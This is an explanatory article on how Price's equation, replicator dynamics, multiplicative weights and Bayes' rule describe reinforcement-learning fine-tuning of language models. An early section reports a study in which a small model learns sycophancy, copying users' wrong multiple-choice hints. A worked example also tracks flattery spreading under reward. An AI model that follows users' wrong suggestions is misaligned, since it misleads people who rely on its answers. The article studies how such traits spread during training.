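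The researchers began with a simulated policy small enough for exact calculation, a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. Each answer had a hidden quality that set its probability of earning a reward of 1. Some answers also had a trait that had no direct effect on reward. The researchers varied how common the trait was and how strongly it correlated with quality, then ran 2,000 GRPO updates without clipping or a KL penalty. The trait spread when it was correlated with high quality and declined when it was correlated with low quality. The running total of the selection terms matched the actual change in the trait's frequency.

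Because the trait values were fixed, the covariance over all 8,192 prompt-answer pairs is by definition the new average trait value minus the old one. The simulation was informative as a check on sampling. Researchers can't sum over every answer a language model could give, so they have to estimate the covariance from a sample. In the simulation, the final running total of these estimates was within 0.0052 of the true change when each update used 64 or more sampled answers. With fewer samples, the error reached 0.0244.

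The next experiment tested whether a language model would learn to follow a user's suggestion. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice sums such as (36 + 22) × 6. Except in a control group, each prompt included a hint, such as that the user's guess was B. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Each of the six conditions had three runs of 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers to each.

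To measure how far the hints swayed a model, the researchers used 512 fixed questions and gave each one two different wrong hints. They took the rate at which the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint pointed to it, and subtracted the rate at which it chose the same option when the hint pointed elsewhere. They call the difference sycophancy, and it is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for a model that always copies them.

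Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. With hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, and in the control group, the effect ended close to zero. The researchers also estimated the change from covariances. After every update, they took answers sampled from the old model, computed each answer's probability under the old and new models, and used the ratio as ω. Averaged over the three runs, the total of these estimates ended within 0.033 of the directly measured change in every condition.

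The pattern across conditions makes sense in terms of reward. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time carries no information. If the hint is right half the time, a model that cannot do the sum can raise its expected reward from 0.25 to 0.5 by copying it. Hint-following fits the definition of a hitchhiking trait, since hints are not part of the reward function. But it is a weaker parallel to the foxes' ears than the simulated trait was, because copying the hint was itself a way to earn reward during training.

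For internal traits, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. They read its internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity of one layer into many separate features, 32,768 in this case. A feature's trait value for an answer was its highest activity at any point in that answer. Before training, they picked 15 features:

- the five whose activity went most strongly with correct answers, with correlations of about 0.26
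- the five that went most strongly with wrong answers, at about −0.38
- five controls with almost no correlation

The features were measured at layer 12, and training changed only the layers above it. The same text therefore always produced the same feature activity, so the transmission term was zero.

Over 20 updates, features associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. Most of this change happened in the first three to five updates, although the model's accuracy on the training problems kept improving. The control features stayed near their starting levels overall. For each update, the researchers compared the estimated covariance with the change measured in separate samples. Across the ten non-control features, the correlation was 0.98 and the slope was 1.02, where a perfect match would give 1 for both.

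A further set of runs let training change every layer, so that transmission could play a part. The transmission term was on average 55% as large as the observed change for the five features that had been associated with correct answers, and 2% as large for the five that had been associated with wrong answers. One feature behaved like the internal feature in the worked example. Between the start and the third update, selection raised its average activity by about 0.10 but transmission lowered it by about 0.15, so the average fell by about 0.05 in all three runs. The fall alone would wrongly suggest that training selected against this feature.

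The estimates for those first three updates were shaky because the policy had changed so much that a handful of answers carried nearly all the weight. The 512 sampled answers were worth between 6 and 12 equally weighted ones. The researchers repeated the measurement with new samples and without probability ratios, and the two terms for this feature again had opposite signs in every run. For one control feature, however, the estimate of selection in one run changed from slightly positive to clearly negative, so a good match on the total change does not guarantee that each of the two terms is accurate.

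### What agreement with an identity can test

The Price equation follows from the definition of ω, so the correlation of 0.98 is not evidence for the equation. The experiments instead tested the measurements, checking whether a few hundred samples are enough and whether the computed probabilities match the ones the model used when it generated its answers. Monitoring traits during training depends on both.

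Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as an accounting mechanism for changes that have already occurred, not as a way to forecast training. Their estimate needs the updated model because ω compares the new probabilities with the old ones. Once that model is available, one could also measure the trait directly, but the covariance separates selection from transmission, which a direct measurement of the average cannot do.

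Forecasting needs more information, even in the example. The first round of reweighting by reward raises flattery by 0.1275, and the second raises it by 0.148. One cannot calculate the second figure from the first alone, because it depends on the new shares and on how reward and flattery covary under them. With three options one can track everything, but for a language model someone would have to add an assumption about how ω and the traits change from one update to the next. Soubki and colleagues call this assumption a closure and leave it to future work.

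They found that a feature's correlation with reward before training generally predicted whether its activity would rise or fall. The Price equation does not guarantee this, because the realised ω need not follow reward. The finding is evidence that ω did follow reward in these runs, at least roughly, though the correlation did not determine the size of the change.

A trait counts as a hitchhiker over a stretch of training if its average selection term over that stretch is not zero. This definition is too inclusive because the Price equation uses the realised ω, which includes sampling luck, so nearly every trait would have a selection term slightly different from zero. Matched runs, like the three per condition here, help to distinguish consistent selection from drift.

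If an unwanted trait spreads, the researchers suggest subtracting a multiple of it from the reward. They did not test this remedy, and judging by the example, it can do harm. Flattery stops covarying with reward if the penalty is about 4.05 times the trait value. The three rewards then become 0.19, −0.02 and 0.36, so B, whose reward was twice A's, now ranks below A.

Altenberg's work on genetic algorithms shows how an identity can mislead people who take it for an explanation. Researchers had long credited the success of these algorithms to the Schema Theorem, which says that patterns shared by above-average candidates become more common. Altenberg derived it from Price's theorem by choosing "contains the pattern" as the trait. The Schema Theorem holds even if the algorithm searches no better than chance. Suppose one candidate is excellent and all others are equally poor. Once the population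 contains the excellent one, its patterns spread as the theorem requires, but recombining it with the others mostly produces more poor candidates. Whether the search works depends on whether fit parents tend to have unusually fit offspring, which the Schema Theorem does not determine.

### Adding assumptions to the identity

Psychologists have tried to turn the equation into a substantive law of learning. Borgstede and Eggert (2021), in *The formal foundation of an evolutionary theory of reinforcement*, start from a population of animals and treat a surviving animal as its own offspring. Learning changes the behaviour of individual animals, so it belongs in the transmission term. They then apply the Price equation again, inside that term, to the variation in one animal's behaviour from one episode to the next.

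An animal has only one fitness, however, so fitness cannot vary between its episodes. Borgstede and Eggert replace it with a statistical predictor of fitness, such as the amount of food found in an episode. Their covariance-based law of effect can be written as

w × Δb = β × Cov(p, b) + δ

Here b is the amount of some behaviour in an episode, Δb is the change in its average, p is the predictor and w is the animal's fitness. β is the slope that relates fitness to the predictor across the population, and δ collects all other influences on behaviour. If a pigeon finds more food in episodes when it pecks more, the covariance is positive and pecking should increase. The authors use the law to explain several known results, including blocking, in which an animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone later paired with the light.

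The law resembles the policy gradient, with food corresponding to reward and behaviour to the score. But REINFORCE generates each update, whereas the law describes the result of learning over extended periods without specifying the mechanism. Without some limit on δ, the law would be compatible with any change in behaviour. Its predictions come from the assumption that δ is small and the claim that reinforcers are events that predict fitness.

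*PRICE-RL* (2026) uses the two terms in a training algorithm that designs biological sequences such as proteins. It splits each update into a selection part, which reweights sequences that the policy already favours, and a transmission part, which moves the policy towards new regions of sequence space. A controller keeps the balance between them near a target that depends on how rugged the reward landscape is. In tests on a protein with 149,361 measured variants, the algorithm tied with AdaLead, an evolutionary search method, after 500 queries and beat it by 12.4% after 8,000. The balance also served as a warning signal when the algorithm was trained on a deliberately poor stand-in for the true reward, triggering an alarm on average 18.6 rounds before a check based on the stand-in's variance.

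*PRICE-RL* uses "transmission" differently from Soubki and colleagues. In their accounting, a rare sequence that becomes common contributes to selection, because its share has changed but the sequence itself has not. *PRICE-RL* assigns a shift towards new sequences to transmission, which is closer to how a biologist treats mutation, where the new sequence is the altered offspring of an old one. The two parts of its update add up to the whole, as in any exact split, so its advantage over AdaLead must come from how the controller balances them.

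## Replicator dynamics, multiplicative weights and Bayes' rule share one update

To predict which options will spread, the Price equation needs a rule for the relative weight ω. Biologists, computer scientists and statisticians each have such a rule, and all three have the same form:

new share of a = π(a) × f(a) / (average of f under the old shares)

The factor f(a) is a number that is never negative. Options with an above-average factor gain share, and the division keeps the total at one. Each field fills in the factor differently:

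- In the discrete replicator dynamics of biology, f(a) is the fitness of type a.
- In multiplicative weights, a learning algorithm also called Hedge, f(a) is exp(η × r(a)).
- In Bayes' rule, the options are hypotheses and the shares are degrees of belief. The factor is the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data if hypothesis a is true. The old shares are the prior and the new ones the posterior.

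Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, and Harper (2010), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, independently pointed out that the replicator update matches Bayes' rule.

### The example in three versions

Let η be ln 2, about 0.693, so that exp(ηr) equals 2 to the power r. Multiplicative weights then changes the running example as follows:

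| Option | Old share | Reward | Factor | Share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 4 | 16 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The fifth column adds up to 4, the average factor. A population whose three types leave 2, 4 and 16 offspring per individual would have the same new shares.

In a Bayesian example, a bag contains three kinds of dice. Sixty per cent have eight sides, 30% have four, and 10% are loaded so that they always land on 1. Someone draws a die, rolls it out of sight and reports a 1. The likelihoods are 1/8, 1/4 and 1, and multiplying them by the prior gives 0.075, 0.075 and 0.1. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.25, gives a posterior of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

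The likelihoods are the factors in the table divided by 16. Dividing by the average cancels any common multiplier, so only the ratios between factors matter. Adding 10 to every reward therefore changes nothing under multiplicative weights, because it multiplies every factor by 1,024. It does change the result of reweighting by reward, which uses the reward itself as the fitness. In multiplicative weights, the reward corresponds to the logarithm of fitness, or of likelihood.

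The two rules are still related. *Making the most of potential* describes a second version of multiplicative weights, with the factor 1 + ηr in place of exp(ηr). The two versions nearly agree when η is small. As η grows without limit, the second approaches reweighting by reward.

After taking logarithms, if each option has its own logit, multiplicative weights adds η × r(a) to the logit of option a, so rewards add up over several rounds. A second round with the same rewards would take C from 40% to 78%.

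### The continuous limit

When η is small, exp(ηr) is close to 1 + ηr and the average factor is close to 1 + ηJ, where J is the average reward. Their ratio is roughly 1 + η(r(a) − J), which is 1 + ηA(a). So

change in the share of a ≈ η × π(a) × A(a)

Dividing by η and letting it shrink to zero gives the continuous replicator dynamics:

dπ(a)/dt = π(a) × A(a)

In the example, the shares initially change at rates of −0.36, 0.12 and 0.24 under replicator dynamics. One step of multiplicative weights with η = 0.1 changes them by −0.037, 0.011 and 0.027, about a tenth of these rates. The ordinary policy gradient changes the shares differently, even when every option has its own logit.

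With constant rewards the equation has an exact solution. Dividing both sides by π(a) shows that the logarithm of each share rises at the rate A(a), so from starting shares π(a), the shares after time t are proportional to π(a) × exp(t × r(a)). A population that follows the continuous dynamics for time ln 2 therefore ends at exactly 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If the rewards vary, their running total replaces t × r(a). Abdelraouf and Shamma (2026), in *Can a Learner Regret Using a No–Regret Algorithm?*, describe replicator dynamics as a learner that adds up each option's payoff and passes the totals through softmax.

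Here, Fisher's theorem means that the average reward rises at the rate Σ r(a) × π(a) × A(a), which is the variance of the reward. This variance is 0.84 at the start.

### A trade-off between reward and change

Multiplicative weights also solves an optimisation problem. Among all possible sets of shares q, the updated shares maximise

η × (average reward under q) − KL(q, π)

The first term favours high rewards, and the second penalises distance from the old shares. To prove the claim, write Z for the average factor and π* for the updated shares, so that π*(a) = π(a) × exp(η r(a)) / Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

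η r(a) = log(π*(a) / π(a)) + log Z

Substituting this into the objective makes the old shares cancel, which leaves

η × (average reward under q) − KL(q, π) = log Z − KL(q, π*)

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so the maximum is at q = π*.

In the example, leaving the shares alone scores 0.693 × 1.6 = 1.109. The update raises the average reward to 2.5 with a divergence penalty of 0.347, so it scores 1.386, the logarithm of 4. Giving everything to C would raise the average reward to 4, but the divergence penalty would be log 10, or 2.303, so it would score only 0.470, less than leaving the shares alone.

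### KL-penalised fine-tuning

Engineers often fine-tune a language model by maximising its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the original model. This is the same objective divided by η, with β = 1/η. The best possible policy is therefore

π*(a) = π(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where π is now the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as a posterior. The original model is the prior, and exp(r/β) plays the part of the likelihood. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that the same mathematics justifies variational inference, a standard method for approximating posteriors.

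Korbak and colleagues use the formula to explain the penalty's purpose. Without the penalty, the policy with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the best-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would occur even with perfect exploration and a perfectly accurate reward. In the example, C would end with 100% of the probability without the penalty, but ends with 40% when β is 1.44, which corresponds to η = ln 2.

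The Bayesian form also covers absolute requirements. If a chatbot must never swear, the likelihood can be 0 for answers that contain a swear word and 1 for all others. The target is then the original model conditioned on not swearing, so acceptable answers keep their relative probabilities.

This posterior is the optimum of the objective, but a given training run may not reach it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes training with a KL penalty as approaching the Bayesian form as it converges. The model may also be unable to represent the posterior exactly, because its parameters limit which probability distributions it can produce.

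A fixed KL penalty measures the policy's distance from the original model, so the optimum for C stays at 40% however long training lasts. Repeated multiplicative weights measures each step from the latest shares, so C rises to 78% in the second round. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, also includes a term that measures each step from the latest policy.

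Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is not an adequate formal framework for fine-tuning. They argue that maximising reward without a divergence penalty leads to collapse, whereas a method that minimises a slightly different KL divergence, and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to maximising reward with the penalty. They therefore credit the divergence term for the success. But *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping the run once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. If stopping early works about as well, the penalty is only one way to prevent collapse.

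Korbak and colleagues also point out a pattern that their account does not explain. In one set of experiments, average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model throughout training. The posterior formula implies this relation for small changes, because when η is small the gain in reward is about η × Var(r) and the divergence is about η² × Var(r) / 2. The formula does not guarantee the relation for large changes.

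Fine-tuning uses exp(r/β) as the likelihood in this account, although it is not the probability of any observed data. Engineers decide how strong the "evidence" is when they choose β, whereas the 1/8 in the dice example came from the shape of the die.

### The regret bound

Multiplicative weights is best known for a guarantee that holds even if rewards change unpredictably from round to round. IST Austria's *Life as a kind of algorithm* (2014) illustrates the algorithm with football betting. A bettor consults experts before every match and gives more weight to those who have predicted better so far. The bettor's regret is the total reward of the best single expert minus the bettor's own total.

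In continuous time, the proof takes one line. The logarithm of an option's share rises at the rate of its reward minus the average reward, and regret is exactly this difference added up over time. Therefore

regret against option a = log(final share of a) − log(initial share of a) ≤ log(1 / initial share of a)

because no share can exceed one. C starts with a share of 0.1, so the learner's total regret for not having chosen C all along never exceeds log 10, or 2.30, no matter how long the process runs or how the rewards change.

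Discrete rounds add a second term. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, then after T rounds

regret against option a ≤ log(1 / initial share of a) / η + ηT / 8

The proof tracks one quantity, W, the average of exp(η × an option's total reward) under the initial shares. It has three steps:

1. W is at least as large as the contribution of option a alone, which is a's initial share times exp(η × a's total reward).
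2. W also equals the product of the average factors from all T rounds, since each round's update divides by one of them.
3. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, says that the logarithm of each average factor is at most η times that round's average reward, plus η²/8.

Taking logarithms, combining the two bounds on W and dividing by η gives the result.

Suppose a bettor starts with equal trust in ten experts and, in each of 1,000 matches, follows one drawn at random according to the current shares. A correct tip earns 1 and a wrong one 0. A step size of about 0.136 minimizes the bound, at 33.9, so on average the bettor ends up at most 34 correct tips behind the best expert, without knowing in advance who that will be.

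The guarantee is simpler for Bayes' rule, where the reward is the log-likelihood and η is 1. The average factor is then exactly the probability that the Bayesian gave to the new data, so the second term disappears. The Bayesian's total log-likelihood is at most log(1/p) below the best hypothesis's, where p is that hypothesis's prior probability. Shalizi notes that all but one of the main results in his paper on Bayesian convergence would carry over to multiplicative weights with a different loss function, if the average loss converges over time.

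Low regret does not ensure a high reward, because regret compares a learner only with fixed choices. Abdelraouf and Shamma considered two options whose payoffs are sin t and −sin t. Replicator dynamics averages zero, as does any fixed choice, while three other learning rules that lack a guarantee of low regret average more. When the payoffs are sin t and a constant 0.5, the same three rules average between 0.374 and 0.467, less than replicator dynamics.

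### Fitness that depends on the population

Shalizi and Harper both treat Bayes' rule as a special case of replicator dynamics, because an organism's fitness can depend on which other types are around, while a hypothesis's likelihood does not depend on how strongly anyone believes the competing hypotheses. Shalizi compares Bayes' rule to natural selection without any source of new variation, in an environment that fluctuates as the data come in.

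Suppose each of two types has a fitness of 2 minus its own share of the population. At shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the fitnesses are 1.2 and 1.8, so the common type declines. Whichever type is rarer is fitter, so the population settles at equal shares. Bayesian updating with fixed likelihoods cannot produce this, because seeing the same evidence repeatedly multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the same number each time, and belief always moves in the same direction.

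Some methods for training language models have rewards of this kind. Test-time reinforcement learning rewards answers that agree with the majority of a sample, without using known correct answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analysed a simplified version in which an answer's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it, which equals the answer's own share. In the running example, the rewards would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with an average of 0.46, so only A would have a positive advantage. If C had started as the most common answer, C's share would have grown instead.

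When two players learn against each other, each option's payoff depends on the other player's shares. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, asked when such payoffs could be the log-probabilities that a hypothesis assigns to the opponent's moves. They proved that this is impossible if one option dominates another, meaning that its payoff is at least as high against every move and higher against some. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, defection dominates cooperation, so the "defect" hypothesis would have to give both of the opponent's moves a higher probability than the "cooperate" hypothesis does. It can't, because each hypothesis's probabilities must add up to one. For a player with two options, the Bayesian reading works whenever neither dominates the other. For a player with three or more, it can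 fail even when no option dominates another.

### Mutation

In all three versions so far, the new share of an option depends on its own old share and its own factor, apart from the common division. Mutation changes this, because members of one type can produce offspring of another. The replicator-mutator equation adds a second step:

new share of a = Σ (share of b after selection) × (probability that an offspring of b is an a), summed over all b

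Suppose each offspring in the example has an 80% chance of keeping its parent's type and a 10% chance of switching to each of the other two. Selection gives shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and mutation changes these to 0.31, 0.31 and 0.38. The combined update is no longer a single application of Bayes' rule, because A now gains share from the offspring of B and C.

The equation still has a probabilistic interpretation. Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, showed that it matches the prediction step of a hidden Markov model, which describes an unseen state that changes over time and leaves indirect evidence. In the dice example, suppose someone may secretly swap the die after each roll, with a 10% chance of switching to each of the other two kinds. An observer who knows this and hears that the first roll was a 1 should assign probabilities of 0.31,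 0.31 and 0.38 to the next die being eight-sided, four-sided or loaded.

Akyıldız concludes that evolution may be closer to tracking a moving target than to learning. Under mild conditions, the influence of old evidence in such models decays exponentially, whereas a Bayesian who believes the truth is fixed gives old and new evidence equal weight.

Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, rejects the comparison with Bayesian learning, which he says holds only for pure selection in infinite populations. He instead treats each mutation as a natural experiment, with the unmutated parent as the control. He splits the change in average fitness into a selection part and a mutation part, and shows that this is the Price equation with fitness as the trait. For the fitnesses 2, 4 and 16, selection raises the average from 4 by 4.2 and mutation lowers it by 0.26, giving 7.94.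 Interpreting the mutation part causally requires assumptions, such as that mutations occur at random with respect to their effect on fitness and that one organism's mutation does not alter another's fitness.

### Options that selection never sees

Without mutation, an option whose share is zero stays at zero, because the update only multiplies each share by a factor. Likewise, a Bayesian who assigns a hypothesis zero probability can never come to believe it. Shalizi proved that when the true hypothesis is missing from the list, the posterior concentrates, under certain conditions, on the hypotheses that diverge least from the truth.

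A softmax policy gives every option a share above zero, so in principle any option can recover. Suppose a fourth option, D, starts with a share of one in a million and earns 3 more than any other. With η = ln 2, its odds against the rest grow at least eightfold in each round, and its share exceeds half after seven rounds.

This calculation assumes that the algorithm has access to D's reward. A training run that samples 64 answers per round would draw 448 answers in seven rounds. If D's share stayed at one in a million, the chance of drawing D even once would be about 1 in 2,200, so a very small share can be as bad as zero when training from samples.

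Hwang and Hwang describe how this happens in test-time reinforcement learning. If the majority answer is wrong, the correct answer can vanish from the samples early in training, so even a perfect checker could not pick it out. They studied ways to keep the policy spread over many answers, one of which pulls it towards equal shares for all answers. With a suitably rescaled gradient, their model of this remedy matches a known equation for selection with uniform mutation. For ten possible answers, only policies dominated by one answer are stable if the strength of the pull is below 0.1, and only the equal-shares policy is stable if it is above about 0.28. Between these values, the outcome depends on where the policy starts.

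They also proved that any such remedy that treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities. It can keep the correct answer from disappearing, but cannot make it more probable than a wrong answer that started out ahead. In an experiment with the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems, they gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a bonus for rare answers. The bonus prevented collapse and made it more likely that at least one of 32 samples was correct, but it reduced the accuracy of a single sample.

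Besides positive shares, multiplicative weights requires the reward of every option in every round, including options that nobody tried. A population meets this requirement because all its types reproduce at the same time, and a bettor can meet it by checking every expert's tip after the match. But a language model in training receives rewards only for the answers it generated.

EXP3, a variant of multiplicative weights, works around this by dividing an observed reward by the probability of observing it and counting all other rewards as zero. If C is drawn in the example, its estimated reward is 4 / 0.1 = 40. The estimate is right on average, since C is drawn a tenth of the time. But with η = ln 2, a single draw of C would multiply its weight by about a trillion and give it nearly all of the share. The step size therefore has to be much smaller, which slows learning.

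### Genes as players

The best-known biological use of multiplicative weights concerns sexual reproduction. Biologists have long debated why sex is so common, since it has disadvantages such as breaking up successful combinations of genes. *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2012) proposed a new view of what selection does in sexual populations. A later version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2014.

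In their model, each gene is a player in a game, and its options are its alleles, the different forms the gene can take. An allele's frequency in the population is the probability that the player chooses it. All players receive the same payoff, which is the resulting organism's fitness minus 1, rescaled. They assume weak selection, meaning every fitness is within a small distance s of 1. They also assume that alleles of different genes occur together as often as chance would predict. They proved that each gene then follows the version of multiplicative weights with the factor 1 + ηr, where the step size η is s.

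An allele's reward in this game is its average performance across the partners it meets in the population. The authors call this mixability, and argue that sexual populations favour alleles that work well in many combinations over alleles that excel in one. MIT CSAIL's *Algorithms, Games and Evolution*, the abstract of a talk by one of the authors, adds that multiplicative weights maximises a trade-off between cumulative performance and entropy, a measure of diversity, and suggests that this could help to explain how populations stay diverse.

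The biologist Nick Barton and two members of his group wrote a commentary on the 2014 paper. As their institute, IST Austria, summarises it, multiplying an allele's frequency by its relative fitness in each generation is already the multiplicative weights algorithm. They compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can derive from either Newton's laws or the principle of least action. The institute presents the analogy between selection and the algorithm as a first step towards exchanging results between evolutionary biology and computer science.

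Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, both strengthened the theorem and weakened the conclusions drawn from it. They showed that the match is exact without weak selection, for any number of genes and any fitness values. One of their examples has a gene with three alleles and a second gene whose two alleles, b1 and b2, have frequencies of 0.4 and 0.6:

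| Allele | Fitness with b1 | Fitness with b2 | Average fitness | Old share | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| a2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| a3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each allele's new share is its old share times its average fitness, divided by the population average of 1.005. These averages depend on the frequencies of b1 and b2, so they will change with those frequencies in the next generation.

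The same example undermines the assumption that alleles combine at random. After one generation, 9.4% of the population carries both a1 and b1, rather than the 8.8% expected from their separate frequencies. Meir and Parkes therefore call the assumption inconsistent with the dynamics it is meant to describe, and do not use it.

They also question whether we can learn anything about the benefits of sex from the trade-off with entropy. The quantity that evolution supposedly maximises follows from convergence alone, whichever equilibrium the population reaches. *Game changing mutation* objects that Chastain and colleagues do not even show that the process converges, or that fitness rises steadily.

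The regret bound is weak for slow evolution because its first term is divided by the step size, which here is the strength of selection. With ten equally common alleles and a selection strength of 0.01, that term is log 10 / 0.01, or about 230. The bound therefore constrains an allele's average performance only loosely until the population has evolved for many times 230 generations.

### The Bayesian labels

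Steven Frank was sceptical of comparing selection with Bayesian updating before he proposed a single law covering both. In *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, Frank (2012) calls the analogy "little more than a match of labels". He grants that the two theories have corresponding structures, but says that this alone gives no significant insight into selection. He leaves open whether anyone could develop the analogy into something more useful.

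The algebra supports him, at least for a single step. Any change in shares can be written as a Bayesian update by dividing the relative weights by the largest of them and calling the results likelihoods. The policy-gradient step in the previous section had relative weights of 0.79, 1.28 and 1.44, which correspond to likelihoods of 0.55, 0.89 and 1. So even if one training step has the form of Bayes' rule, that is no evidence that the model is reasoning. The comparison becomes testable when someone specifies the likelihoods in advance, as KL-penalised fine-tuning does with exp(r/β), or claims that they stay the same as the shares change.

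Frank prefers to describe selection in terms of information. He proved that selection raises average log fitness by the sum of the KL divergences from the old shares to the new and from the new to the old. This result also follows from the definitions. In the example with fitnesses of 2, 4 and 16, the divergences are 0.347 and 0.277, and average log fitness rises by their sum, 0.624.

The analogy has been more useful to statisticians. Shalizi found his theorems on Bayesian convergence by treating hypotheses as competing replicators, and later wrote the proofs in standard statistical terms.

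## Why the ordinary policy gradient is not replicator dynamics

In the running example, replicator dynamics and the policy gradient produce the same three numbers, −0.36, 0.12 and 0.24. Replicator dynamics applies them to the shares of A, B and C, while the policy gradient applies them to the logits. The policy gradient's extra step from logits to shares makes the two processes behave quite differently.

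### How the shares move

If the steps are small enough to treat time as continuous, gradient ascent moves each logit at the rate

dz(a)/dt = π(a) × A(a)

The logarithm of a share is the option's logit minus log Σ exp(z(b)). That second part rises at the average of all the logit rates, weighted by the shares. Subtracting it and multiplying by π(a) gives

dπ(a)/dt = π(a) × [π(a) × A(a) − Σ π(b)² × A(b)]

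The right-hand side of the replicator equation is only π(a) × A(a). *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) identified the policy gradient's extra factor of π(a) as a weakness, because it slows the growth of any option that has become rare.

In the example the sum is 0.36 × (−0.6) + 0.09 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 2.4 = −0.156, which gives these rates:

| Option | Share | Advantage | Replicator dynamics | Policy gradient |
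|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.36 | −0.1224 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.0828 |
| C | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.24 | 0.0396 |

Under replicator dynamics, C gains twice as much share as B, but under the policy gradient B gains twice as much as C, even though C's reward is twice B's. Relative to its own size, C still grows faster than B under the policy gradient, but only 1.4 times as fast, compared with 6 times as fast under replicator dynamics.

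The best option can even lose share under the ordinary policy gradient. If the rewards stay at 1, 2 and 4 but the shares are 0.3, 0.69 and 0.01, C's logit rises at a rate of only 0.023, because C is so rare, while B's rises at 0.193. B's faster rise makes C's share fall at a rate of about 0.0005. Under replicator dynamics, C's share would rise at 0.023.

This decline is temporary. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that under continuous gradient ascent on softmax weights, the probability of every option with less than the highest reward eventually falls to zero. The average reward rises throughout, at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. In the running example that rate is 0.2016, whereas Fisher's theorem gives 0.84 for replicator dynamics.

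### How long a rare option takes to spread

Two options are enough to show the difference in speed. Let the better one earn 1 and have share p, let the other earn 0, and let a single logit control p. With η = 1, the share p grows at these rates:

- Replicator dynamics: p(1 − p)
- The plain policy gradient: [p(1 − p)]²
- GRPO in large groups: [p(1 − p)]^1.5, because it divides the plain gradient by the standard deviation of the reward, √(p(1 − p))

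Rad and colleagues derived the third equation. Integrating each rate gives the time the better option needs to reach a share of 50%:

| Starting share | Replicator dynamics | GRPO | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 5.3 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 19.7 | 108 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 63.1 | 1,013 |

With a step size of 0.01, a time of 108 takes about 10,800 updates. For small starting shares p, the time grows roughly like log(1/p) under replicator dynamics, 2/√p under GRPO and 1/p under the plain gradient. If a good answer starts out ten times rarer, replicator dynamics takes another 2.3 units of time, while the plain gradient takes about ten times as long.

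The ordinary policy gradient differs from replicator dynamics because a policy learns from the outputs it draws. An option with a 1% share makes up 1% of the draws, so its logit moves correspondingly little on average. Organisms, by contrast, reproduce at the same time, so a type's relative growth does not depend on how common it is.

The speed of the policy gradient also depends on how the model represents its shares. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) gives each of two options its own logit. Its equation for the share has the same squared factors, multiplied by 2 because one logit rises while the other falls. This cuts the plain gradient's time from 1% to 50% from 108 to 54. Replicator dynamics is defined on the shares themselves, so its speed doesn't depend on how the model represents them.

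With two options and fixed rewards, the policy gradient and replicator dynamics always move the shares in the same direction. This can fail with three options, as the shrinking share of C shows.

### Equally good answers

A mathematics problem may have several correct solutions that all earn a reward of 1. Under replicator dynamics their relative shares stay fixed, because the logarithm of the ratio between two shares changes at the difference between their rewards. Under the policy gradient it changes at the rate

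π(a) × A(a) − π(b) × A(b)

so if two options have the same positive advantage, the more common one pulls ahead. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that its lead over an equally good rival keeps growing for as long as training continues.

Suppose two correct answers start with shares of 20% and 10%, and a wrong answer has the remaining 70%. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, replicator dynamics gives the correct ones 66% and 33%. The policy gradient gives them about 92.5% and 6.5%, so the 2 to 1 lead has grown to about 14 to 1. GRPO follows the same path at a different speed, since it divides both logit changes by the same standard deviation.

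Rad and colleagues found this winner-take-all pattern in their equations for GRPO, but they found the opposite pattern among wrong answers. The most common wrong answer's share falls fastest, so the wrong answers' shares become more equal as they shrink.

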